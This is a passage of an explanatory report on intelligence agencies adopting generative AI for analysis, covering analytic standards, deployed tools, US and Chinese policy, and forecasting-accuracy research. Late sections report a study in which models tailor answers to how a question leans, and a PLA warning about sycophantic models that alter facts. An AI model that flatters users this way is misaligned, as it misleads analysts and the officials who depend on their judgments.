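# Should Intelligence Agencies Use Generative AI for Intelligence Analysis?

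## What analysts do, and what agencies already use

Intelligence analysts turn information about foreign governments, armed groups and other threats into judgments that officials can act on. In the United States, 18 government organizations collect or analyze this information. They make up the intelligence community, which the Director of National Intelligence (DNI) coordinates. Over the past few years, these agencies have begun giving their staff generative AI, software that produces text, images or other content. Most of the debate concerns large language models (LLMs), the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Supporters argue that agencies have to use them because of the volume of data and the competition with China. Critics expect confidently worded errors, a decline in analysts' skills, leaks, dependence on a few companies and unaccountable surveillance.

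### From raw reports to a key judgment

The hardest questions arise in all-source analysis. An all-source analyst judges what is happening, or what will happen, by combining every kind of reporting: reports from agents, intercepted communications, satellite imagery, and open sources such as newspapers and broadcasts.

In an invented case, Norland has moved two brigades close to its border with Sudmark, and the White House wants to know whether Norland will attack before June. The analyst has four reports. A satellite photograph shows the brigades with tents and fuel trucks but no bridging equipment, although a river marks the border. In an intercepted call, a supply officer complains that his fuel will last only until the 14th. A CIA source in the capital heard from a cousin in the ministry that Norland's president has decided to seize a border town. A provincial newspaper has announced road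 closures for an annual exercise that ends on the 14th.

The analyst asks how good each report is and which explanations it fits. Tents and fuel trucks fit an attack, an exercise or a bluff about equally well, so they do little to help the analyst choose among them. The missing bridges and the fuel date count against an attack. The agent's report supports one, but it is second-hand, and the cousin may have wanted to impress. Norland could also have planted the newspaper notice. The analyst then writes a key judgment, the sentence at the top of the paper that may be all a busy official reads: "Norland is unlikely to attack Sudmark before June." Further down, the analyst states moderate confidence, because the judgment relies heavily on one phone call and on the assumption that no bridging equipment is in a nearby depot. If such equipment moved forward, the judgment would change. Colleagues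 review the draft before it goes out.

Analysts call these methods of sourcing, testing and qualifying a judgment "tradecraft." Congress demanded standards in 2004, after the September 11 attacks and the mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programs. The intelligence community's current standards are in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the DNI's office (ODNI). The first version dates from 2007, and the DNI approved the standards again in 2015 and 2023, according to the official page *IC Analytic Standards*.

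Under the directive, analysts must describe the quality and credibility of their sources, including a source's access, motives and possible bias, and the chance of deception by an adversary. The paper must therefore mention the cousin in the ministry. Analysts must distinguish what the reports contain from their own assumptions and conclusions. They must assess plausible alternatives (here the exercise and the bluff), especially when uncertainty is high or when an improbable event would do great damage. They may not shape a judgment to suit an audience or a policy, so they could not write "unlikely" just because the White House had already promised Sudmark that there would be no war. An ombuds at ODNI hears complaints from analysts who believe that someone has distorted the analysis.

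For likelihood, the directive has a fixed vocabulary. The analyst must use one of two sets of terms, each tied to a range of probability:

| First set | Second set | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
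| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

Confidence is separate from likelihood and describes how good the evidence and reasoning are. Analysts are not allowed to put a confidence level, such as "moderate confidence", in the same sentence as a degree of likelihood, because readers confuse the two.

Under rules like these, a small change in wording can change the meaning of finished intelligence. A summary that changes "unlikely" to "very unlikely" still reads smoothly, but it lowers the stated chance of a Norland attack from 20–45 percent to 5–20 percent. A summary that leaves out the cousin presents family gossip as a report from the CIA's source in the capital. A tired person or a machine might make either mistake.

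### How a language model writes, and why it makes things up

An LLM is a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. It splits the text so far into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for every token that could follow. After "Norland has moved two brigades to the," the token "border" gets a high probability and "opera" a very low one. The software picks a token, usually one of the likelier ones, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Further training, in which people or other programs score the answers, teaches the model to follow instructions. But the model still works by predicting plausible text, which may not be true. If an analyst asks for the name of Norland's deputy chief of staff, a model trained on little text about Norland may still produce a plausible-sounding name. This is a hallucination,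 a fluent statement that is false or has no source, and to the analyst it looks just like a correct answer.

Retrieval-augmented generation reduces the problem. A search program first fetches documents that bear on the question, say the four Norland reports, and supplies them to the model along with the question. The model writes its answer from these documents and cites them, so an analyst can check it against the cited reports. The answer can also draw on that morning's reporting, or on secret material that no developer had for training. But the search may still miss the one report that contradicts the rest, and the model may still merge two reports or cite a document that does not support the claim. And if Norland did plant the newspaper notice, the answer will repeat the deception and cite the notice correctly.

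### Tools in service and tools on the way

Osiris, a chatbot for open-source material, is the first LLM that the CIA disclosed. By 2024 thousands of analysts across the intelligence community were using it, according to SecurityWeek's *Insider Q&A*, an Associated Press interview with Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's chief technology officer. He said they used it mainly for summarization, because no analyst can read all the media that the agency collects each day. Analysts then dig into the specifics, and they must still be able to explain their data and how they reached their conclusions. Mulchandani compared a hallucinating model to a drunk friend in a bar, whose remarks are unreliable but may jolt a listener out of a fixed line of thought.

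Jennifer Ewbank ran the CIA's digital directorate until early 2024. In *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, she said that Osiris summarizes open-source reporting and lets the user question it, challenge assumptions or explore other scenarios, but does not produce analytic products. In the Norland case, Osiris would have found the newspaper notice and perhaps suggested the bluff, but the analyst would have written the paper.

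A year later, in June 2025, then-DNI Tulsi Gabbard told an Amazon Web Services conference that the community had deployed a chatbot across its agencies and opened its top secret computing clouds to AI applications. ODNI's *DNI Transcript at AWS Summit* (2025) also records a rare performance figure. Gabbard said that eight people used to need 48 hours to comb through 10,000 hours of media, and that one person with AI tools now needs one hour. Eight people can put in at most 384 hours of labor in that time, so they must have sampled or searched the media rather than watched all of it. The comparison is therefore between two ways of skimming, and Gabbard did not say how much either one misses.

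The fullest recent account of the CIA's plans comes from its deputy director, Michael Ellis, who spoke on April 9, 2026 at an event of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an advisory group on AI and national security. According to Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, Ellis said the agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. The article does not identify the report's subject, its sources or who checked it. Still, generating a report with AI goes beyond the limit Ewbank set out for Osiris.

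In the same speech, Ellis said the CIA intends to build AI "coworkers" into analysts' software in the coming years. They would sort incoming material, flag trends, help draft key judgments, edit drafts for clarity and compare them with tradecraft standards. Within a decade, Ellis expects officers to manage teams of AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

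Ellis promised that the coworkers would not do the analysts' thinking for them. Some of the planned tasks fit that promise. A program that flags a sentence for mixing confidence with likelihood is proofreading, and the analyst can see at once whether it is right. Drafting key judgments is harder to reconcile with the promise. The key judgment in the Norland case is eight words long, and choosing the word "unlikely" was the analysis. An analyst who chooses that word and has the machine polish the sentence is working much as before, but one who approves a word the machine proposed has become a reviewer.

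Officials at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, have mostly talked about using AI to sort what the agency collects, which is far more than its staff can examine. Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* reported that David Imbordino, the head of NSA's cybersecurity directorate, said in September 2026 that the agency was looking at how AI could "triage so much more." He expected work that now takes days or weeks to go much faster. He was describing an ambition, although NSA has used older forms of AI for decades. A few weeks earlier, NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, had said that the agency wanted access to every commercial model and was in extensive talks with leading developers, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026). GovCIO Media's *Defense Intel Agencies Use AI to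 Counter Advances by Iran, China* reported that Kosiba said at the same event that the agency aims to help analysts, not replace them, and that people give the final approval on whether its AI systems comply with the law.

One commercial model seems to be in use at NSA. Axios reported in April that the agency was using Mythos, an Anthropic model, even though the Pentagon had blacklisted the company (*Scoop*, 2026). By June, about six Anthropic engineers were working on site, according to Small Wars Journal (2026), which was summarizing a Financial Times report based on anonymous sources. Mythos is best known for finding weaknesses in software, so its use at NSA is poor evidence that anyone there relies on an LLM to judge what a foreign government will do. Axios also reported that British intelligence officials have said they can use the model through their country's AI Security Institute.

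The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes satellite and aerial imagery, has gone furthest in automating finished intelligence products. In June 2025 its director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said that NGA was circulating products that no human hands had touched, including to the highest levels of government. Each has a border with the words "machine-generated GEOINT," short for geospatial intelligence. Breaking Defense's *'No human hands': NGA circulates AI-generated intel, director says* explains that software also fills in the label, which varies to show whether a machine interpreted the image, distributed the result, or both.

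Whitworth was talking about imagery, and the report contains no mention of LLMs. Picking out vehicles in a photograph is a narrower job than weighing an agent's hearsay against an intercept, and people can check the answer against the picture. Whitworth still wanted a person to double-check the machine where the stakes are high, as in targeting, warning and the safety of navigation. NGA did not release the label's full text, so outsiders cannot tell whether it includes an error rate. The agency has also begun a pilot to accredit imagery models. Defense Daily's *NGA Launches Accreditation Pilot for AI Models* reported that evaluators examine how sound a program's development and testing procedures are.

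There is little public information about how other agencies use AI. Lieutenant General James Adams, who directs the Defense Intelligence Agency, said in August 2026 that machines should take over rote tasks so that analysts can concentrate on analysis, but that is a goal, not a description of a tool. The National Reconnaissance Office, which runs the spy satellites, already uses AI to test spacecraft and calibrate equipment, according to GovCIO Media, but its principal deputy director said it still had to work out how to search the imagery with AI. Both agencies, like NSA and NGA, belong to the Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense. In May 2026 the department announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks.

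Agencies are also reorganizing around AI. Collins (2026) reports in *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* that NSA planned to begin a reorganization in October 2026 that includes a mission center for AI, with full operation due in January 2027. CIA Director John Ratcliffe wants his agency to take "smart risks" and correct course as it goes. He has overhauled its digital directorate and opened a single office for dealing with technology companies.

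Much of what an outsider would need to judge this work remains secret. Mulchandani would not name the CIA's suppliers in 2024, and the agency kept its LLM projects other than Osiris classified. In their public accounts, the officials do not say how many finished papers contain text drafted by a model, which secret reporting the models can read, or how often reviewers catch a mistake. Agencies have a fair reason for some of this secrecy, because a list of a model's weaknesses would help anyone trying to deceive it. The accounts show that agencies use these tools, and Gabbard's shows that one of them is fast, but none includes any measure of accuracy.

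### The rules, and the rules still to come

In October 2024 President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), the first general policy on AI for national security agencies. AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* is an unofficial copy of the text. A separate framework that accompanied the memorandum sorted uses of AI by risk. It prohibited some outright, such as tracking people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights. It allowed high-impact uses, for example classifying a person as a suspected terrorist, only with safeguards such as risk assessments, testing and human oversight. It also prohibited agencies from circulating intelligence that rested solely on AI output without clearly warning readers that it did. NGA's label fits that rule well.

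On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed the replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance," so it also removed the framework's lists, including the rule about warnings. In the White House's *Fact Sheet*, the administration complained that the old policy had burdened adoption with ideological mandates and left the military dependent on single suppliers. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a move from governance first to speed first. Civil liberties advocates have attacked it, including EPIC in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

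Trump organized NSPM-11 under four headings: adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Under adoption, agencies must make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff "without delay." They had 120 days to revise their purchasing so that they can bring in new models quickly from several vendors. The aim is to close the gap between what the public can use and what national security staff can. Adaptation means fitting commercial or open-source systems to the mission, and building systems in-house where security requires it.

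The provisions on assurance and accountability are more general. Systems must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and agencies must test them. No agency may use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unlawful surveillance. Commanders and agency heads remain accountable for meeting these obligations, but the provisions give little guidance to an analyst reviewing a machine-drafted key judgment. NSPM-11 does not list prohibited analytic uses, and it has no rule on telling readers that a machine wrote the text. Trump left such detail to later documents.

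Two of those matter most here. The Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget office had until September 3, 2026 to issue a policy for governing AI in national security systems. Edwards (2026) reported in *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy* that Trump re-established that committee about a week after signing NSPM-11. The new policy should follow the government's guidance for civilian systems where appropriate. Since that guidance has a high-impact category, some version of the old list could return. The Secretary of War, acting through NSA's director, and the DNI had until October 3 to submit standard methods for testing and evaluating AI.

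No published copy of either document is known as of early December 2026. The documents may still exist, because NSPM-11 only requires officials to submit the testing methods for review, with publication to follow "where appropriate," and it also provides for a classified annex. Agencies may therefore be working under rules that outsiders cannot read. The public can read the order to adopt AI quickly, but cannot see the tests that a model must pass first.

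Some narrower guidance is public. In March 2026 the Information Security Oversight Office at the National Archives issued a notice on handling classified information with AI tools (ISOO, 2026). A community standard on open-source and commercial information now covers how analysts should cite such material, including AI-backed services, Executive Gov reported. ICD 203 remains in force and does not mention AI. Its sourcing standard requires analysts to identify the methods behind their judgments, which one could read as a duty to disclose a model's part in the work. Its objectivity standard requires them to be aware of their own assumptions and reasoning, which is harder when a machine wrote the first draft of that reasoning. A report from Harvard's Belfer Center (2024) called for an update to the directive to make clear who owns the analysis. The current DNI, Jay Clayton, may have to take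 a position on this. In October 2026 the White House put him in charge of an AI task force with 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities, according to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

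## The case for adoption, at speed or under conditions

The officials and advisers who want analysts to use language models disagree about how much checking has to come first. The usual view in Washington is that agencies should start now and fix problems as they find them. Supporters of this approach argue that agencies collect far more than people can read, that language models can do much of the reading, translating and drafting, and that rivals, above all China, will use them. They conclude that delay will do more harm than early mistakes. A mainly British group accepts most of this, but wants agencies to validate the tools and explain their uncertainty to the officials who rely on them.

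### The argument for speed

The argument for adopting AI in intelligence work is older than ChatGPT. In January 2021 a task force at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, argued in *Maintaining the Intelligence Edge* that AI would help agencies stay ahead of capable adversaries, and that the agencies' culture was a bigger obstacle than the technology. Two months later the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created, urged the intelligence community to become "AI-ready" by 2025. The commission wanted agencies to use AI more on open sources, adopt risk rules that would let new technology in faster, and build systems that would continuously combine reporting of every kind.

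Agencies have done part of this. They have Osiris for open sources and the community-wide chatbot, and in 2026 they took steps toward faster purchasing. But there is no public evidence that any agency has a system that continuously combines all its reporting.

Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive who chaired the commission, later founded the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), the group that hosted Ellis's speech. SCSP's *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), which drew on workshops with the Australian Strategic Policy Institute in Washington and Canberra, gives the most detailed account of what language models might do for analysts. An analyst usually rests a paper on a few strong pieces of evidence found and weighed by hand, so she may miss the one that contradicts her. SCSP expects a model to draw on far more reporting at once. The model could also suggest reasons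 why a country might see unrest. These need only be plausible, because the analyst can then look for the evidence.

SCSP also saw a use for models in structured techniques such as the analysis of competing hypotheses, in which an analyst compares each report with every explanation to see which explanation is most consistent with the reports. Analysts often skip these techniques because they take so long. With three explanations of Norland's behavior, four reports require only 12 comparisons, but 4,000 reports would require 12,000.

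Support for these proposals came mostly from the opinions of workshop participants, who agreed that generative AI would not replace analysts for now. The practitioners among them also saw a drawback in letting software filter incoming reports. Analysts build expertise partly by reading marginally relevant material, which a very precise filter would remove.

In response to the faults of the models of the time, SCSP urged managers to make "reasoned bets" on what models would do in three to five years. It predicted that within three years they would probably deliver well-reasoned assessments at scale. The bet on general capability looks sound, since models have improved quickly and AI agents, which SCSP listed among the advances to come, are now in ordinary use. But this progress doesn't show whether models have improved as much at judging a foreign leader's intentions.

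SCSP's next major report, *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025), was more cautious on that question. It found that no AI system could reliably predict geopolitical flashpoints. Wars and coups are rare, and researchers have recorded them inconsistently, so models have little to learn from. Leaders also make impulsive or opportunistic decisions, which are hard to foresee even with good secret intelligence.

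Balakrishnan and colleagues still recommended an expensive joint program for the United States and Britain. Agencies would first agree on common standards for data about conflicts. They would then build a set of specialized models, and analysts would compare the outputs as data points, not accept them as finished intelligence. Finally, the agencies would run a simulation thousands of times to explore how a conflict might start. Balakrishnan and colleagues argued that the expense must be weighed against the damage from a surprise that the system might have prevented. That comparison is fair, but it depends on how likely the system is to prevent a surprise, which nobody can yet quantify.

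Ratcliffe (2026), the CIA's director, said in *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit* on June 30 that the agency could not wait for a risk-free approach to new technology because "it doesn't exist." He said that before he took office, buying a technology for the whole agency took as long as 24 months on average, and a security assessment took at least nine more. The process often took three years or more, by which time the product was out of date. His goal is to complete most acquisitions within six months, and he reported nearly 400 acquisitions in half a year. He also said that it would not be misplaced to call frontier models' capabilities "akin to digital nuclear weapons," but that only people can decide which path to follow.

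Waiting three years for a tool is a poor way to be cautious. If most of that time goes to paperwork, an agency can shorten the wait without losing any safety. The number of acquisitions shows that the CIA is buying faster, but that is only part of what Ratcliffe's argument needs. He did not say how long the security assessment takes now, or whether anyone measures a tool's accuracy on analytic work before analysts receive it.

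### What China's military wants from language models

Good public evidence shows that China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), wants language models for intelligence work, but there is much less evidence about how it uses them or how well they perform.

The best-known example is ChatBIT. Researchers at the PLA's Academy of Military Science and at civilian universities built it from Llama 13B, an openly released model from the American company Meta. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a study for the security company Recorded Future, described the researchers' claim that ChatBIT could support intelligence analysis, strategic planning and command decisions. In their paper, the researchers also warned that current language models hallucinate badly and are unsuitable for direct use in open-source intelligence.

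Haver also found several patent applications. A research academy of Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, proposed training a Chinese model on agents' reports, intercepts, imagery and open sources so it could support every stage of intelligence work. Military researchers designed another model to turn English-language websites into short Chinese briefs. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, has described wider Chinese efforts to combine satellite feeds, cyber intelligence and intercepted communications with AI.

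Purchases are better evidence than patents, which show what inventors hope to build. Haver found hundreds of likely references to generative AI in Chinese military and defense-industry purchasing records, but only three likely purchases or attempted purchases for intelligence. One was a system to watch the internet for signs of a disease outbreak. Fifteen other projects were plausible but unconfirmed. Separately, a contractor called TRS claimed to have supplied several military customers with an open-source intelligence model based on DeepSeek, a Chinese language model. Haver did not test the companies' technical claims and warned that sellers have a reason to exaggerate.

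Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined a larger set of purchasing records in *China's Military AI Wish List*, covering more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Some were for systems that would use news, social media and business data to predict social unrest and political tensions, which is close to an all-source analyst's job. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick described an August 2025 request for a DeepSeek-based system to translate, extract key information, answer questions and draft documents. American agencies want AI for much the same forecasting and document work.

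Chinese military researchers have trained domestic systems on the outputs of OpenAI and Anthropic models, according to a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents (AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026).

Chinese authors share many of the worries of American critics. Haver cites an article in which military researchers warned that the limits of ChatGPT-like tools in command systems could have catastrophic consequences. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* describes Chinese experts' complaints about unstable outputs, tests on small samples and reasoning that nobody can inspect, although much of that discussion concerned combat systems. *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026) reports that in June 2026 PLA Daily, the military's official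 newspaper, called for action against models that alter facts to match a user's biases.

Ideology also complicates China's use of generative AI. Researchers at a Chinese police university feared that ChatGPT would bring "Western capitalist values" into intelligence work. Haver warned of the opposite danger, that a model built to conform to Communist Party ideology could make Chinese analysis less objective. An analyst who asked such a model how Taiwan's voters would react to a blockade might get the answer the Party prefers.

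### What a rival's adoption proves

None of this shows that language models improve analysis. A request for a system shows what a military unit wants, and the PLA may want the wrong thing. Probasco and colleagues found mostly small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggest that the PLA is experimenting. They also noted that the PLA sees decision-support systems as a way to make up for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps. An agency with experienced analysts would gain less from a substitute for experience. Haver considered outcomes for the PLA ranging from significant improvement to significant failure, depending partly on whether it judges its own experiments accurately. If it misjudges them, the United States would copy its mistake by hurrying to keep up.

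Competition in intelligence also differs from competition in missiles, because the CIA's estimate of China gets no worse if a Chinese analyst gets through the American press in an hour instead of a day. One side's advantage in generative AI matters when both sides have to react to the same events, as in a crisis over Taiwan, or when one side uses the tools to deceive the other.

Probasco and colleagues argue that China's short purchasing cycles are a reason for the United States to buy and experiment faster, because the side that runs more trials learns sooner what works. Balakrishnan and colleagues add that agencies need to use generative AI to understand how to warn about it. Haver expects that Chinese services could use it to produce convincing false material aimed at Western analysts. Analysts who have watched a model invent a ministry document will be better prepared to doubt such material.

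Advocates of adoption also point to rivals' intent. In early 2026 a Chinese company boasted that it had tracked more than 100 American warships by cross-checking ship and flight data. American officials and former analysts doubted that Chinese firms could penetrate US stealth communications, but one official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the intent was the larger concern, even if the capability did not yet exist.

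These replies make a good case for broad access, training and many trials, but a weaker one for using AI in key judgments. China's interest gives the CIA a reason to test quickly whether a model can help estimate the chance of a Norland attack, but it isn't evidence that the model can.

### The British conditions

*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest statement of the British position. It was written for the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. The work was commissioned by the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which produces all-source assessments for the government, and GCHQ, the British counterpart of NSA.

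CETaS accepts the argument from volume and argues that agencies have a duty to use AI where it is useful, because British analytic standards require comprehensive coverage and an agency that refuses useful AI risks breaching them. In a foreword, the head of GCHQ and the chair of the Joint Intelligence Committee warned that without AI their analysts could end up "drowning in data." But Hughes and colleagues also found that AI adds to the uncertainty already present in intelligence, because its outputs are probabilistic and its reasoning is often opaque. A summary may combine sources of very different reliability, and errors may pass from one model to the next.

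The researchers reviewed the literature and held interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials between June 2023 and January 2024. They also ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials responded to a threat to an election, using fictitious output from a machine learning program that classified data. The officials questioned this output much more closely than they would other intelligence. All were uncomfortable with a model whose reasoning they could not interpret, and they asked for corroboration from other sources. They trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to explain why. They would start an investigation based on AI output, but would not take high-stakes action on that output alone. One participant admitted to knowing too little about AI to make a decision confidently.

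The exercise was small and used a single scenario, and the participants knew researchers were watching them. It also measured what made officials comfortable, which may differ from what makes a model accurate. The paper predicts that officials will ask for less assurance as AI becomes familiar, which could happen even if the models don't improve.

Hughes and colleagues made six recommendations:

- The government's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment should write guidance with standard terms for AI's limitations, and say when a paper must disclose that AI contributed.
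- Papers should stay readable for non-specialists, with technical detail available on request.
- The body that trains analysts should find out what new skills they need.
- Officials who use intelligence, and their staff, should receive basic training on AI and how agencies test it.
- Experts should offer short briefings before high-stakes meetings where a decision depends on AI.
- A formal program should accredit AI systems for robustness, security, transparency and known bias, while each organization checks whether a system suits a particular problem.

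They also proposed a way to reflect a model's uncertainty in the final paper. Suppose a model flags social media accounts as part of a foreign campaign. The analyst looks at where its training data came from and at its error rates, including the share of flagged accounts that belong to the campaign and the share of the campaign's accounts that it finds. From these she rates how accurate the model is and how consistent it has been, and combines the two into one rating of "statistical confidence." That rating helps her choose the likelihood term and the confidence statement in the paper. The minister sees only this wording, and the analyst remains responsible for the judgment.

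The method suits a program that sorts accounts, because someone can count its hits and misses, but it suits a language model less well. If an analyst asks why Norland moved its brigades, there may be no set of similar questions with known answers from which to calculate an error rate. Supporters of fast adoption can also point out, as Hughes and colleagues acknowledge, that checking outputs by hand may use up the time the tool saved.

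It is unclear how far British agencies have carried out these recommendations. CETaS later wrote the 2025 report on strategic warning with SCSP, and British intelligence officials say they have access to Mythos, but neither fact shows that an accreditation program is operating.

### Checks before use, or after it

The two sides are closer than Ratcliffe makes them sound. SCSP wants AI tools to meet US analytic standards. Where nobody can explain a model's reasoning, it suggests that analysts treat the model like a human source, judging it by its past performance, spot-checking its inputs and looking for corroboration. CETaS asks for much the same. It also encourages analysts to experiment with models in simulated settings and does not want a label on every minor use.

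Supporters of adoption disagree about what agencies may do before a model has a track record. Approval in advance can be slow, and SCSP expects agencies to update their models several times a year, so a long accreditation could finish after the model it covers has gone out of service. The CIA would then be back to buying outdated tools. Correcting mistakes after use works only if someone notices them. A linguist can catch a bad translation the same afternoon. But a forecast that an attack is "unlikely" allows for a chance of up to 45 percent, so a single outcome wouldn't show whether the model had judged well, and the agency would have to score many such forecasts to find out.

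The CETaS proposals would require a model to be accredited, and officials to have an account of its limits, before anyone could base a high-stakes decision about Sudmark on its output. Analysts could start using the model sooner under Ratcliffe's approach, but the agency would discover some of its limits while analysts were already using it.

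## Whether the tools improve or weaken analysts' judgment

Intelligence scholars disagree about how language models affect analysts' reasoning. Debora Pfaff of National Intelligence University made the case for concern in June 2026 in *Studies in Intelligence*, the CIA's journal. She argued that better sensors and faster computers mostly changed the material analysts worked with, but that an LLM is "a co-author of analytic reasoning" because it proposes hypotheses, summarizes evidence and writes explanations.

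Pfaff thinks this influence starts while the analyst is still framing the problem. Suppose the analyst on the Norland case asks a model why the president might have moved the brigades, and it lists an attack, an exercise and a bluff. She will probably sort every later report under those three headings. If the president really moved them to get two ambitious generals out of the capital, she may never think of that explanation.

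Pfaff expects other harms too. Fluent text seems authoritative, so analysts may give it too much weight, and busy analysts may accept it without much thought. Models tend to push users toward the most common interpretation. Junior analysts who take their questions to a chatbot instead of a mentor miss conversations that would have taught them to judge evidence. Pfaff bases these predictions on theories of how people think with tools and colleagues, not on experiments with analysts.

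She proposes five remedies. Analysts should mark what the AI contributed and record the prompts they used. Managers should insist on dissent, devil's advocacy and structured techniques. Teams should consult several models alongside human judgment, so that one tool does not push everyone toward the same answer. Analysts need training in how models fail. Agencies should keep logs and review cases in which an AI-derived judgment led to a mistake.

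William Schlickenmaier, a former senior analyst at the CIA, worries more about agencies that change too little. In *Agile Analysis* (2023), he pointed out that companies selling satellite images had led the public discussion of Russia's preparations to invade Ukraine, and that officials could now buy what only spies used to provide. He proposed a seven-step process in which all-source analysts and collection experts would work in teams with data engineers and software developers. In September 2026 he went further, arguing in *Software-Defined Intelligence* that agencies risk becoming obsolete before they notice unless they rethink the whole craft and adopt new investments and policies to match. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* argues that agencies use AI to speed up a production process that dates from the years after the Second World War, when information was scarce, although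 they could now replace it.

The Ukraine example supports only part of this. Commercial images showed anyone who looked that Russia was massing troops, but officials needed analysts to tell them whether Vladimir Putin would use those troops, and the images did not show that.

Writing under a pen name as a counterintelligence analyst, Martin describes intelligence in *AI and Expertise* as a form of delegation. Officials cannot sit in on a foreign government's meetings, so they rely on an intelligence service to collect information and interpret it. If so, an analyst who uses a model is passing on part of a job that officials delegated to her. That is easiest to defend where she can check the result. She can compare a summary with the original newspaper article, but if she uses the model to assess how far to trust a source in a ministry, she has to redo the assessment to know whether it was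 right.

### How good analysts are without the tools

Whether a model helps depends partly on how well analysts do without one. Agencies rarely measure the accuracy of their forecasts, but *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examined 1,514 forecasts that one intelligence unit made between 2005 and 2011. Each had a numerical probability, and experts tracked what happened afterwards.

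Mandel and Barnes used the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting error. It takes the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and squares it. The average over all forecasts is the score, and lower is better. Suppose an analyst makes ten judgments and seven prove true:

| Probability stated each time | Error when true | Error when false | Average over ten |
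|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Suppose an analyst makes ten judgments and seven prove right. Stating 90 percent confidence each time scores no better than always stating 50 percent, because the three confident mistakes are penalized so heavily. Stating 70 percent each time gives the best score of any constant estimate. It is also well calibrated, meaning that the stated confidence matches how often the judgments prove right. In the vocabulary of ICD 203, the analyst who stated 90 percent wrote "very likely" where "likely" was correct.

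Calibration alone still gives her a score of 0.21. To do better, she has to tell in advance which seven judgments are the true ones. The analysts in the real unit were good at this. Their average score was 0.074, while someone who gave the events' overall rate of occurrence as every forecast would have scored 0.240. They were on the right side of 50 percent in 94 percent of cases. Mandel and Barnes left out about a fifth of the numerical forecasts, which were too vague to score cleanly, and forecasts that used words such as "could" with no number attached. The average stayed below 0.10 when they added either group back.

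The analysts' main fault was too little confidence, especially on hard and important questions. Mandel and Barnes found that a simple conversion, for example treating 75 percent as 90 and 90 as 100, would have corrected most of this. It cut the average gap between stated and actual frequencies from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. They fitted the conversion to the same forecasts they then scored, so it might improve new forecasts less. An agency could still try it immediately without buying an AI model.

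*Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a follow-up covering 3,622 forecasts, found no support for the idea that the earlier forecasts were accurate because the questions were easy, as when asking whether a country will go to war in the next six months. The 2,013 forecasts the researchers could score used words such as "likely", and they were also well calibrated, though again underconfident. Key judgments were as accurate as the rest.

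These results set a demanding standard, though they do not measure the CIA's performance. A model that beats the average commentator on foreign affairs might still worsen the judgment of a unit like this one.

### How accurate the models are

The argument that models should forecast well starts from human limits. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) points out that AI systems have far more information available than a person does, more computing capacity and "unwavering consistency." An analyst who has read a few hundred reports on Norland has less to draw on, and she becomes less consistent as she tires.

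The claim about consistency looks doubtful. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) tested fourteen frontier LLMs on made-up data with a known correct answer, varying whether the request leaned toward a particular conclusion. The models that were most accurate when the request was neutral were often the most easily swayed. An analyst who asks "What is Norland doing?" may therefore get a different answer from one who asks "What shows that Norland is bluffing?" ICD 203 bars analysts from tailoring a judgment to please an audience, but a model can, without anyone noticing, tailor its answer to please the analyst who asked.

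Newer models have since replaced many of those fourteen, and they may be more consistent. But an agency cannot assume so from a high score on a general test of ability, because such tests mostly don't measure consistency. It would have to ask the same question in several ways and compare the answers.

CSIS's *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions* found a different kind of slant in models such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama, which it tested with more than 60,000 questions and answers drawn from 400 scenarios by international relations scholars. In a crisis, some widely used models were much more likely than others to recommend escalation. All the models were more likely to recommend it to the United States, Britain and France than to Russia or China. Outside crises, the models strongly preferred cooperation, which the researchers attributed to the large amount of writing about Western-led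 institutions.

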